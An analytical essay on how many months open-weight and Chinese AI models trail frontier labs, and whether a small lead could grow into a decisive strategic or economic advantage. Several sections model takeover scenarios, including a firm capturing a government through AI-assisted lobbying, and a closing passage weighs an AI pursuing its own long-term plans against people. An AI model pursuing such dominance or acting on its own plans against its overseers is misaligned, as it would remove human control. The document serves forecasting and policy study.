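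Researchers measure the lag by finding the date when the leaders had a follower's current score. The research group Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average gap was four months.

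The result depends heavily on how Epoch AI defined "significantly better". It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. A model that is probably still worse can meet that standard. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

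The frontier also advances in jumps, which makes the lag ambiguous. The R1 model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, scored 139.7 in Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o1-mini, released four months earlier, scored 136.6, and its o1, released five weeks earlier, scored 142.7. R1 was therefore four months behind if the lag is measured from o1-mini, which it slightly outscored, or five weeks behind if it is measured from o1, which it nearly matched.

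The lag in months can shrink just because the leading models improve faster, even if followers' scores get no closer to theirs. Open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points in early 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The leading models have improved by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024, so they gain 8 points in about seven months. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. At that pace, 8 points would take 16 months.

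### One model, five lags

The choice of tests matters even more. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares it with American models and quotes Z.ai's own description. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The last row of the table applies the stricter of Epoch AI's two tests to its published scores.

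| Measure | Comparable US model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's description | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all tests | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI's index | Just below Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |

Developers can tune their models to public tests, which probably explains part of the spread. CAISI (2026) found a similar discrepancy for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had chosen and about eight months behind on CAISI's. V4 Pro scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three mathematics competitions, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language. CAISI is an American agency assessing a Chinese rival, but it committed to its tests before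 seeing the results.

Open-weight models in general also lag further behind on private tests than on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and put the lag at 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that its own four-month estimate may be too low for this reason.

### What a gap in score is worth

On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 has roughly 13 times the odds. GPT-5.5 almost never fails on a task that V4 Pro solves 95% of the time, so a firm with easy tasks, such as sorting invoices, could switch to the cheaper model and lose little. On a task that V4 Pro solves 5% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 41% of the time. A firm with tasks that hard, such as hunting for software flaws, could lose most of its results by switching.

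A follower can be close to the frontier and still not be good enough for paid work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, although its scores made it one of the closest followers ever. It describes the later open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but the comparison shows why a lag in months is a poor guide to lost business. Customers leave the leader once a cheaper model can do their particular job, however far the frontier has moved by then.

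### Open-weight and Chinese models

The evidence doesn't show open-weight models steadily closing the gap. Epoch AI's average lag of four months for early 2026 is slightly longer than its three-month average for January 2023 to October 2025. In cybersecurity, Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). An October estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months.

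Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. The gap looks much smaller in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* reports that the index put the top American model only 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one in March, by 1,503 points to 1,464 on Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers.

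The percentage means little because Arena uses Elo ratings, as chess does. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the lead to 1.6% without changing any predictions. By the Elo formula, a 39-point lead means that users prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. This edge is small, but users who judge a single answer may not notice a difference that would decide whether an agent finishes a long task.

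The dispute sharpened in July 2026, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. American officials and executives had taken comfort in a lead of six to 12 months, but Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that this lead might have collapsed. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

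Broader measures suggest a smaller change. Epoch AI gives K3 a score of 157.3, slightly below the 158.6 of GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released more than four months earlier. K3's lag is therefore near the short end of the usual range for Chinese models. The blogger thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that a preliminary score fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

K3 did much worse in a joint British and American test of hacking ability. According to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, the leading American models gained the ability to run code of their choice on the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and K3 in none. A security agency could therefore reasonably deny that China had caught up, even if a buyer choosing a model for ordinary office work could reasonably say it had.

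### Near parity at the top

The leading American laboratories' models perform more like one another than like their followers' models. In Epoch AI's index, the two best models from OpenAI and the two best from Anthropic scored between 161.1 and 162.5, a range smaller than the uncertainty in each score. All four were released between April and July 2026. OpenAI set 10 of the 13 records on the index between September 2024 and June 2026. Google took the record twice, and OpenAI regained it after 16 and 23 days.

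Even well-funded American companies can fall out of this group. The best models that Google, Meta and xAI had released by the end of July scored between 154 and 155, below K3.

These scores cover only models that developers have made available for testing. An event in October 2026 gives some evidence about models they have not released. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that any algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the problem's size. On 26 October, OpenAI published a refutation produced by AI. Anthropic published another, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which reports that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input.

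Anthropic's model can't have learned its algorithm from OpenAI's proof, because it had the algorithm ten days before OpenAI published. Researchers had failed to settle the question for about 25 years, so if one laboratory were a year ahead of the other, it would be a remarkable coincidence for both to settle it in the same month. Still, this is a single problem, and a famous one that both had reason to try. A better test of parity would also count the hard problems that only one of them solved.

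The proof spread much faster than the ability to find it. Other researchers posted simpler versions within days, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

### How followers catch up

Published methods once helped followers a great deal, but the leaders now publish less. According to Fudan University's summary of the AI Index, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how many parameters their models have or how much data they used. Rivals can still learn from a product that something is possible. OpenAI's first reasoning models showed that training a model to think before answering was worth the effort, and DeepSeek had a competitive version four months later.

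Engineers who change employers bring details that papers leave out, especially which expensive experiments failed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers talent as one way for developers with little computing power to compete. The effect of this inside knowledge is hard to measure, because a good engineer would help a new employer even without knowing any secrets.

Open weights let a rival skip training altogether. They also help developers in the leading country. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese models. Running the largest open-weight models still takes a lot of hardware. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each, so most users will have to rent access to it from someone with a data centre.

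In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer pays for the answers but not for the research that made them possible. Radar Digital's *China expands use of US AI models for training* (2026) describes an investigation of more than 300 documents, which found that Chinese developers do this on an industrial scale.

How much distillation contributes is unclear. In thezvi's view, Moonshot would use it even if it helped only a little, but a model as large as K3 might have performed about as well without it. This matters because a follower that depends on a leader's outputs would slow down if the leader did. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, staff and data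 from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels. If the leaders paused, one follower with a six-month lag could catch up while another with the same lag stayed stuck behind them.

Matching an old result takes less computation than first achieving it did, which helps every follower. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, almost six months after GPT-5, and scored 1.8 points lower on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with about an eleventh of the computation used for GPT-5, although the GPT-5 estimate is speculative.

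### What keeps the leaders ahead

Computing power is the hardest advantage for followers to copy. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs*, and OpenAI spent even more. More computing power lets a developer try more ideas, train larger models and serve more customers. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only about six months behind by CAISI's broad measure, so a developer can evidently outspend a rival tenfold and still lead by only months.

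The gap could widen again. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Ahmed named American export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers.

The leaders' unreleased models add to the lag. If an open-weight model is six months behind the best released model, and that model's developer has had a better one internally for three months, the full lag is about nine months. Followers can't distil a model they can't access, so withholding a model delays both copying and competition. But a developer that waits too long to release a model loses sales to rivals, who may have one just as good.

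A developer can give a model only to chosen users, which is an option between secrecy and general sale. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release immediately because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

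The selected defenders had a head start of about two months before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so the defenders may have kept part of their advantage after that.

CAISI's results suggest that how quickly rivals catch up also depends on the skill. CAISI compared Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which went on sale in the same month, and with GLM-5.2. It tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off.

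| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a known flaw into an attack (ExploitBench) | 57% | 41% | 21% |
| Security puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 66% | 71% | 39% |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 80% | 78% | 42% |

On two of the three tests, a rival's product almost immediately performed about as well as Anthropic's. Anthropic's lead was in turning software flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at this task, but found it unclear how much better the model was at discovering flaws.

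Open-weight models matter most to defenders because anyone who runs one can remove its safeguards. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute had warned that defenders have only "a short window to prepare". If open-weight models trail the trend by four to seven months and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of it, open-weight models would take about 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview's skill at writing attacks. This estimate assumes that progress continues at the same pace.

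A short head start can have lasting value for defenders, because a flaw they repair in May stays repaired when attackers get the same model in June. A trader with two months of exclusive access would keep her profits from those months but lose her advantage once her rivals caught up.

### How fast an older model loses value

An AI developer's lead in capability lasts months, and its lead in sales can be shorter. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between models by changing one line of text. A trained model doesn't wear out, so any loss of value comes from customers finding something better.

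The typical frontier model lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period (its first four weeks on sale) and three quarters within 20 weeks. After a year, it kept about 4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 80% of revenue in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks after Anthropic released its own next model.

A model can lose market share without losing revenue. The marketplace grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier model's first year, so models still on sale at the end of that year earned about as much as they had near the start. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their revenue would have fallen by 67–78% if the marketplace had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue.

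They attribute about four fifths of the lost share to rivals' newer models, and most of the rest to the developer's own newer models. Timing alone can't establish this, because models lost about 23% of their share in the four weeks after a rival released a comparable model and about 21% in the few four-week periods without such a release.

Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at which models gained the share. They had to assume that the appeal of some group of products stayed constant, and chose models at least 26 weeks old whose prices hadn't changed. With age cut-offs between 12 and 45 weeks, the part attributed to rivals is 76–90%, but with a 52-week cut-off it falls to 53%. Rivals' new models are probably the main cause, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as "four fifths".

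The theory behind the study is a version of the Red Queen. A model that never changes should lose share at a yearly rate of

θ(1 − s)g,

where s is its current share, g is how much the capability of competing models grows in a year, and θ measures how strongly customers respond to capability. In programming, θ is about 3 and g about 1, which gives a half-life of about 12 weeks. The measured half-life was nine weeks.

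On average across 12 kinds of use, the measured rates were close to the predicted ones, including for models released after the period used to estimate θ. The formula is less reliable for individual uses. For translation, it predicted a half-life of about 22 weeks, but frontier models lost no share during their first year.

The loss of share was measured directly, while θ and the part due to rivals are statistical estimates rather than simulation results. The figures cover customers who can switch easily and leave out large firms with negotiated contracts, which Zhang and colleagues expect to switch more slowly.

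By the same estimates, an advantage of a tenth of a standard deviation in capability raises a model's share relative to its competitors by about 30%, which is why developers still race for small leads. Customers gain from the race too, because new models offer the same capability for less. After adjusting for quality, the price of using AI fell by about 71% a year, so a task that cost $100 would cost $29 a year later. Developers rarely cut the prices of existing models, so a firm has to keep switching to newer ones to get the full saving.

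Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer gains from building a model and carries into later ones loses about 40–50% of its value in a year, compared with 96% for the model itself. A rival that matches the current product may therefore still be less able to build the next one.

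## Can a small lead in AI grow into dominance?

Rivals trail the leading AI developers by months, which may sound too short to matter. What such a lead is worth depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every d months, a developer that is L months ahead has

2^(L/d)

times its rival's capability. A six-month lead is worth a factor of 2 if capability doubles every six months, but a factor of 64 if it doubles every month. In a ratio contest with r = 1, a competitor with twice its rival's capability wins 67% of the time, and one with 64 times wins more than 98% of the time.

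Six months is a realistic doubling time for effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as extra computing power. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses an estimate that better software alone has recently produced about that rate of growth. But a model with twice the effective compute isn't twice as good at winning customers or wars, so the percentages above only illustrate how much the pace matters.

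### From a time lead to a decisive advantage

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) as technological and other advantages great enough for their holder "to achieve complete world domination". Many people found such an advantage plausible only if AI improved in a sudden jump. Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed in a 2019 essay, "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage". *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) restates his argument and explains why he had come to think part of it was wrong.

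Kokotajlo uses "soft takeoff" to mean a period in which AI changes the world much as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that a 30-year technological lead was too small for domination during much of history, but enough during and after the Industrial Revolution, when technology was changing faster. If the required lead shrinks in proportion to the pace of change, a lead of between four months and three years would be enough in a soft takeoff. Leads of that length are fairly common today, so a company or country might only have to keep one for a few years.

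A small lead in AI could be hard to keep, because spies, hackers and departing staff spread the leader's ideas. If the leader protects its inventions by refusing to sell them, it loses revenue, and a rival that does sell may overtake it. But the leader attracts talent and investment, collects more data from its users, and can lobby for rules that hold rivals back. Kokotajlo expected AI secrets to be easier to keep than those of the Industrial Revolution, when spies had decades to steal from a whole economy.

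Followers can also pool what they know. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas, each of five followers has 40 that no one else has, and everyone's progress is proportional to the number of ideas they can use. Each follower alone progresses 40% as fast as the leader. If the followers share, each has 200 ideas and progresses twice as fast as the leader. But they would have to trust one another with their best work, which competing companies rarely do.

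### Kokotajlo's correction

According to Kokotajlo, his critics had missed a more basic mistake, which was that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 30 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If progress everywhere then becomes ten times as fast, the rival finds 300 ideas a year and needs less than four months to find the missing 90. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 900 ideas that the rival lacks.

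By Kokotajlo's own rule, the lead required for domination would also have shrunk tenfold, from 30 years to three. The leader would still have a tenth of the required lead, so faster progress would not have brought it closer to dominance.

Suppose one developer has a six-month lead over its rival and capability has been doubling every six months, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 2. Capability then starts to double every month. If both developers speed up on the same date, the leader stays ahead by a factor of 2, but its lead shrinks to one month. If each developer speeds up only when its own AI reaches a certain level, the leader speeds up six months before its rival. By the time the rival reaches that level, the leader is ahead by a factor of 64.

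A small lead in AI can become enormous when each developer has to make its own progress, but progress that everyone shares leaves the lead about as valuable as before. Kokotajlo expected that a leader would keep little of its lead, measured in time, if it made only 10% of its discoveries itself and got the rest from public research. He thought that doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one company a decisive advantage. He gave no calculation for the 30% figure, so it is best read as a guess.

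A company would still be far weaker than a major state. Kokotajlo answered that the company might take control of the government without having to fight it, through AI-assisted lobbying and political campaigns, as small groups have often gained control of large countries.

### Two gaps that feed each other

Sytsma's model, published by the American research organisation RAND, describes a lead that grows through ordinary economic activity, even if the leader neither uses force nor intends to dominate anyone. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that keeps reinforcing itself until nothing the follower can afford to do would restore the balance in time.

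The model has two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower. The technology gap, x, measures how much better the leader's technology is. The deployment gap, z, measures how much more widely its economy uses AI. Both are on a logarithmic scale, so 0 means equality and 0.1 means that the leader is about 10% ahead. If both blocs have all the computer hardware they want, and any initial head start has ended, the gaps change at the rates

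dx/dt = λ_x·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λ_z·z.

When λ_x and λ_z are negative, each gap shrinks on its own as the follower copies the leader's technology and starts to use it. The other two terms counteract this. The leader learns from wider use of its AI, which improves its technology at a rate set by β, and better technology leads its businesses to use more AI at a rate set by ρ.

Suppose λ_x and λ_z are both −0.2 a year, so that each gap alone would shrink by about 18% a year. The technology gap grows only if βz is larger than 0.2x, which means that z/x must be above 0.2/β. The deployment gap grows only if ρx is larger than 0.2z, which means that z/x must be below ρ/0.2. Both can grow together only if 0.2/β is smaller than ρ/0.2, or βρ > 0.04. For any negative λ_x and λ_z, the condition is

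βρ > λ_x·λ_z.

When the condition holds, any lead eventually grows. The table starts with both gaps at 0.1 and assumes that investment responds quickly to higher productivity, which makes the income gap equal to x + z.

| β and ρ | βρ | Leader's income as a multiple of the follower's, at the start | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.22 | 1.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.22 | 4.4 |

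In every row, the follower would catch up if the two gaps didn't reinforce each other. Matching the leader's models for a time also doesn't guarantee the follower the same economic results. It can still fall behind, because the leader's wider use of AI keeps improving the leader's technology. RAND's plain-language summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, makes this point about DeepSeek's R1, which many people took as a sign that American and Chinese AI would converge.

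An intelligence explosion corresponds to a positive λ_x. The leader's better AI then helps it improve its technology faster than the follower can copy that technology, so the gap grows even without help from deployment. The gap grows faster when λ_x is larger. With no other feedback, a 10% technology lead would become a hundredfold lead in about 8 years if λ_x were 0.5, but in about 39 years if it were 0.1.

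In the equations, a lead can grow forever, which no real lead can do. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap would level off at a very large size.

### When chips are scarce

A shortage of chips, data centres or electricity limits how widely the leader can use its AI, which slows the growth of the lead. But a richer leader can also afford to build more of them. Let λ_h be the rate at which a gap in hardware shrinks by itself, and μ the strength with which higher income raises investment in hardware. If other investment adjusts quickly, the lead grows when

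βμ > λ_x(λ_h + μ).

Sytsma chose values of μ from 0.003 to 0.1 to represent extra spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3% to 10% of GDP a year. The lower figure is close to spending on cloud computing in 2025, and the upper one represents a wartime mobilisation.

When λ_x and λ_h are both −0.2, β must be above 13 at the lower end to meet the condition, but only above 0.2 at the upper end. Sytsma's range for β stops at 1. At these catch-up rates, hardware investment could increase the lead only if a country devoted a share of its economy to AI several times as large as the world did in 2025.

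Slow investment in other kinds of capital, such as factories and vehicles, has a smaller effect. When hardware is plentiful, this slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but can't stop it, because the technology and deployment gaps keep widening each other.

### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. Depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, 20–24% of runs converged towards equality, while in 39–62% the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) included self-reinforcing AI progress (a positive λ_x). Hardware investment was the main cause in another 80, and the loop between technology and deployment was the main cause in two.

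These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. λ_x was equally likely to take any value from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the runs, roughly 2,500, had self-reinforcing progress by assumption. Of those, 78% reached the hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, about 5% reached it and more than half converged.

A reader who sees a 10% chance that λ_x is positive, and accepts all the other assumptions, would get a hundredfold gap in about 13% of runs instead of 51%. But they may not accept the ranges for β and ρ. Sytsma acknowledges that these parameters have no empirical precedent, and lets both vary from 0 to 1. When both are at their midpoints, βρ is 0.25, more than twice the largest value that λ_xλ_z can take when both rates are negative. The ranges therefore favour divergence even without an intelligence explosion.

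Sytsma's upper limit for λ_x, about 0.5, is based on a scenario by Eth and Davidson (2025) in which automated research makes software progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma took a fourfold speed-up and assumed that only the leader has it, that half of software progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the gain is not copied.

This calculation gives how much the technology gap would widen in a year, whereas λ_x is multiplied by the size of the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good as the rival's. A λ_x of 0.5 widens the gap more slowly than the scenario implies for smaller leads, and faster for larger ones.

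In many of the runs that diverged, the gap was growing but hadn't reached a hundredfold after 20 years. The leader's income in these runs was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. Those leaders had a decisive economic advantage under Sytsma's definition, but a follower would have had decades to respond.

### Stopping a lead that has started to grow

Sytsma also repeated the runs that had ended in a hundredfold gap, but let the follower intervene once the leader was five times as rich. One policy restricted the leader's access to advanced chips, slowed its research and limited its investment in hardware. The other kept the leader's AI out of third countries' markets. The table shows how often the strongest version of each policy prevented the hundredfold gap.

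| Follower's policy | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict chips, research and hardware investment | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Keep the leader's AI out of other markets | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When the follower acted earlier, the strong version of the first policy worked in about 25% of the runs with self-reinforcing progress. Sytsma concludes that an early response usually achieves more than a stronger but later one.

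The policies did poorly against self-reinforcing progress partly because of how Sytsma defined them. Even the strongest restrictions lowered λ_x by only 0.06, while its positive values ran up to 0.5, so AI progress remained self-reinforcing in most runs. A policy that cut the leader's research more sharply would have done better in the model, but a follower five times poorer than the leader might not be able to impose one.

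Sytsma's simulations also make the strong assumption that AI can replace human workers in every task, works reliably and stays under its owners' control. If people are still needed for some of the work, adding more AI raises output less, so the same gap in deployment may take longer to produce a large gap in income.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could become dominant just by growing. He first observes that countries growing at the same steady rate keep the same shares of the world economy. Two economies of size 60 and 40 that both grow by 5% a year will still divide the total 60–40 in a century.

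That could change if AI and robots could do all human work. A country could then use its output to build more workers, which would produce more output and still more workers. In Davidson's simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy:

dY/dt = kY², which gives Y = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t).

With k = 0.001, an economy of 60 starts by growing 6% a year and an economy of 40 starts at 4%.

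| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Under the formula, the larger economy becomes infinite shortly afterwards, so the formula must fail before then. Davidson calls the analysis speculative and acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth nearly this much.

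Countries that trade freely with each other grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could outgrow it by trading together. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest alone. Davidson considers this possible because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A 25% share cannot rise eightfold, but if the American economy became eight times as large relative to the rest of the world's, its share would be 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

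But no country can make everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that are essential for producing advanced chips, and a country that cut itself off from trade would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson replies that a leader with more than half of world output could survive a break in trade better than its partners could. It could therefore negotiate terms that let it keep pulling ahead, or withdraw from trade gradually.

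Davidson takes copying more seriously than any other objection. Rivals can learn from just an announcement, as they did from OpenAI's o1, and foreign buyers can take apart a robot or a phone. American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad, because most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are there. An American AI could show workers at a factory in Germany how to build robots that build more robots there.

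Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Current American policy partly favors spreading it. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrial countries pulled ahead of the rest, and describes a strategy of achieving dominance through technology exports. Exports could make other countries dependent on American suppliers, but by Davidson's reasoning they would also help those countries catch up.

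The expectation of dominance can cause harm even if it is mistaken. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that an all-out race between states that expect the winner to stay ahead for good would endanger American security. They propose making the US AI industry more resilient to discourage attacks on it, drawing on how the superpowers stabilised their nuclear rivalry.

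### Coalitions, companies and the solar system

A bloc that outgrew everyone else might split. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the world economy. If 51 of them trade only among themselves, they can outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to join the first coalition. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could overcome this, and that a single country wouldn't face this problem because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

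Davidson thinks a single company could also outgrow the world, though he considers it unlikely. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then have to turn it into factories and machines before the monopoly ended. Davidson puts the rest of the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company with $1 trillion of capital and nine months left in its monopoly would overtake it only if its capital doubled every month, reaching $512 trillion. He expected capital to double about once a year after AI could replace human workers. At that rate, the company would have $1.7 trillion when its monopoly ended. He later said that faster doubling was more plausible if an intelligence explosion in software came first.

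A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader claimed resources that nobody owns yet, such as the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. Suppose a country with 90% of the world economy takes 90% of the energy available in the solar system. Its share hasn't grown, but when its rivals later match its technology, it still has nine times as much energy as all of them together.

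### How much does AI speed up AI research?

An intelligence explosion requires AI to make AI research much faster. The threefold to sixfold speed-up that Sytsma used is an estimate for a future in which AI has automated the research, so it doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research now.

Any part of the research that AI can't speed up limits the overall speed-up, as reviewing and testing did for the programmers in Demirer and colleagues' study. If people, or experiments that must run for a fixed time, account for a fraction f of the original work, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/f, however fast the rest becomes. A fourfold speed-up requires f to be no more than 25%, and a sixfold one no more than 17%.

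Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, point out that most tests of AI's ability to improve AI use tasks with easily checked answers. AI has advanced rapidly on these tasks, but they see a widening gap between its performance there and on open-ended work, such as deciding which question deserves a year of research. When they asked leading AI agents to conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

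That result is evidence against the claim that AI can already replace AI researchers, but it is weaker evidence about how much AI speeds them up. If an agent finds a way to train the next model with 10% less computing power, the developer can check the saving directly and doesn't need a publishable paper. Much of the work of improving AI may therefore be closer to the tasks that agents do well. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models, which should show how long the gap lasts.

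Faster research widens a lead only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals. If two developers have AI researchers of about the same quality, both speed up at around the same time, and the leader stays ahead by the same factor. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be in roughly this position, judging by their published products. Countries and companies should worry most if they have access only to the leaders' products, and not to the models the leaders use internally.

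### Is intelligence what decides the contest?

Some people doubt that greater intelligence would bring dominance even to someone who kept it from rivals. François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, argued in "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" (2017) that intelligence depends on its surroundings, and that a brilliant mind can't achieve much without the knowledge and tools of its civilisation. He pointed out that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. Yet its progress hasn't exploded, because new discoveries keep getting harder to make.

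Science is a better comparison for diminishing returns than for relative advantage, because most scientists publish their discoveries, which speeds up everyone's progress together. A company that kept its discoveries private could pull ahead of its rivals even if each discovery were harder than the last, as long as its rivals faced the same difficulty later and with worse tools.

Barak and Edelman distinguish short-term work, such as designing a bridge, which others can judge when it is finished, from long-term strategy, such as running a company, which may take years to judge. They expect AI to surpass people at much short-term work. But people can use that AI too, so the relevant contest is between an AI that follows its own long-term plans and people who have AIs as engineers and advisers.

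An AI would probably have little advantage in a contest over markets or politics, because both are chaotic and small forecasting errors grow quickly. If those errors double every month, a planner with information a thousand times more accurate can see only about ten months further ahead. A company's directors would also be reluctant to follow an AI chief executive whose strategy they couldn't check until years later.

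Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests as evidence that leadership depends on more than intelligence. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, below the 7.4 of medical doctors, but earned three times as much. But average scores also rose from 5.8 for the heads of the smallest firms to 6.7 for the heads of the largest, so intelligence may matter more as the organisation grows. All these people were within the normal human range, so their scores don't show how an AI far outside it would perform.

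A competitor can also become dominant without long-term plans that nobody else can understand. Barak and Edelman count hacking, technological research and economic production among the tasks that suit AI best. In Davidson's model, a country far enough ahead in production outgrows the rest even if its leaders are ordinary strategists. An AI that can't predict events further ahead than people can may still win by reacting faster, making a new short-term plan whenever events go against it.

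Barak and Edelman's argument about AI that improves itself is stronger. If AI improves mainly because developers use more computing power, better software alone can't cause runaway improvement, and the developer has to obtain more chips. This makes sudden dominance less likely, but a developer could still gain dominance more slowly by investing in hardware, as Sytsma describes. Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022, when reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by rewarding success, had achieved little outside games. Developers have since used it to train models for programming, mathematics and work as agents, so AI that pursues a goal through many steps is no longer a distant prospect.

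### Bottlenecks slow followers too

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will adapt more slowly, which will limit how fast AI has effects. For example, an AI may find a promising drug in a day, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies without becoming a separate species that competed with people.

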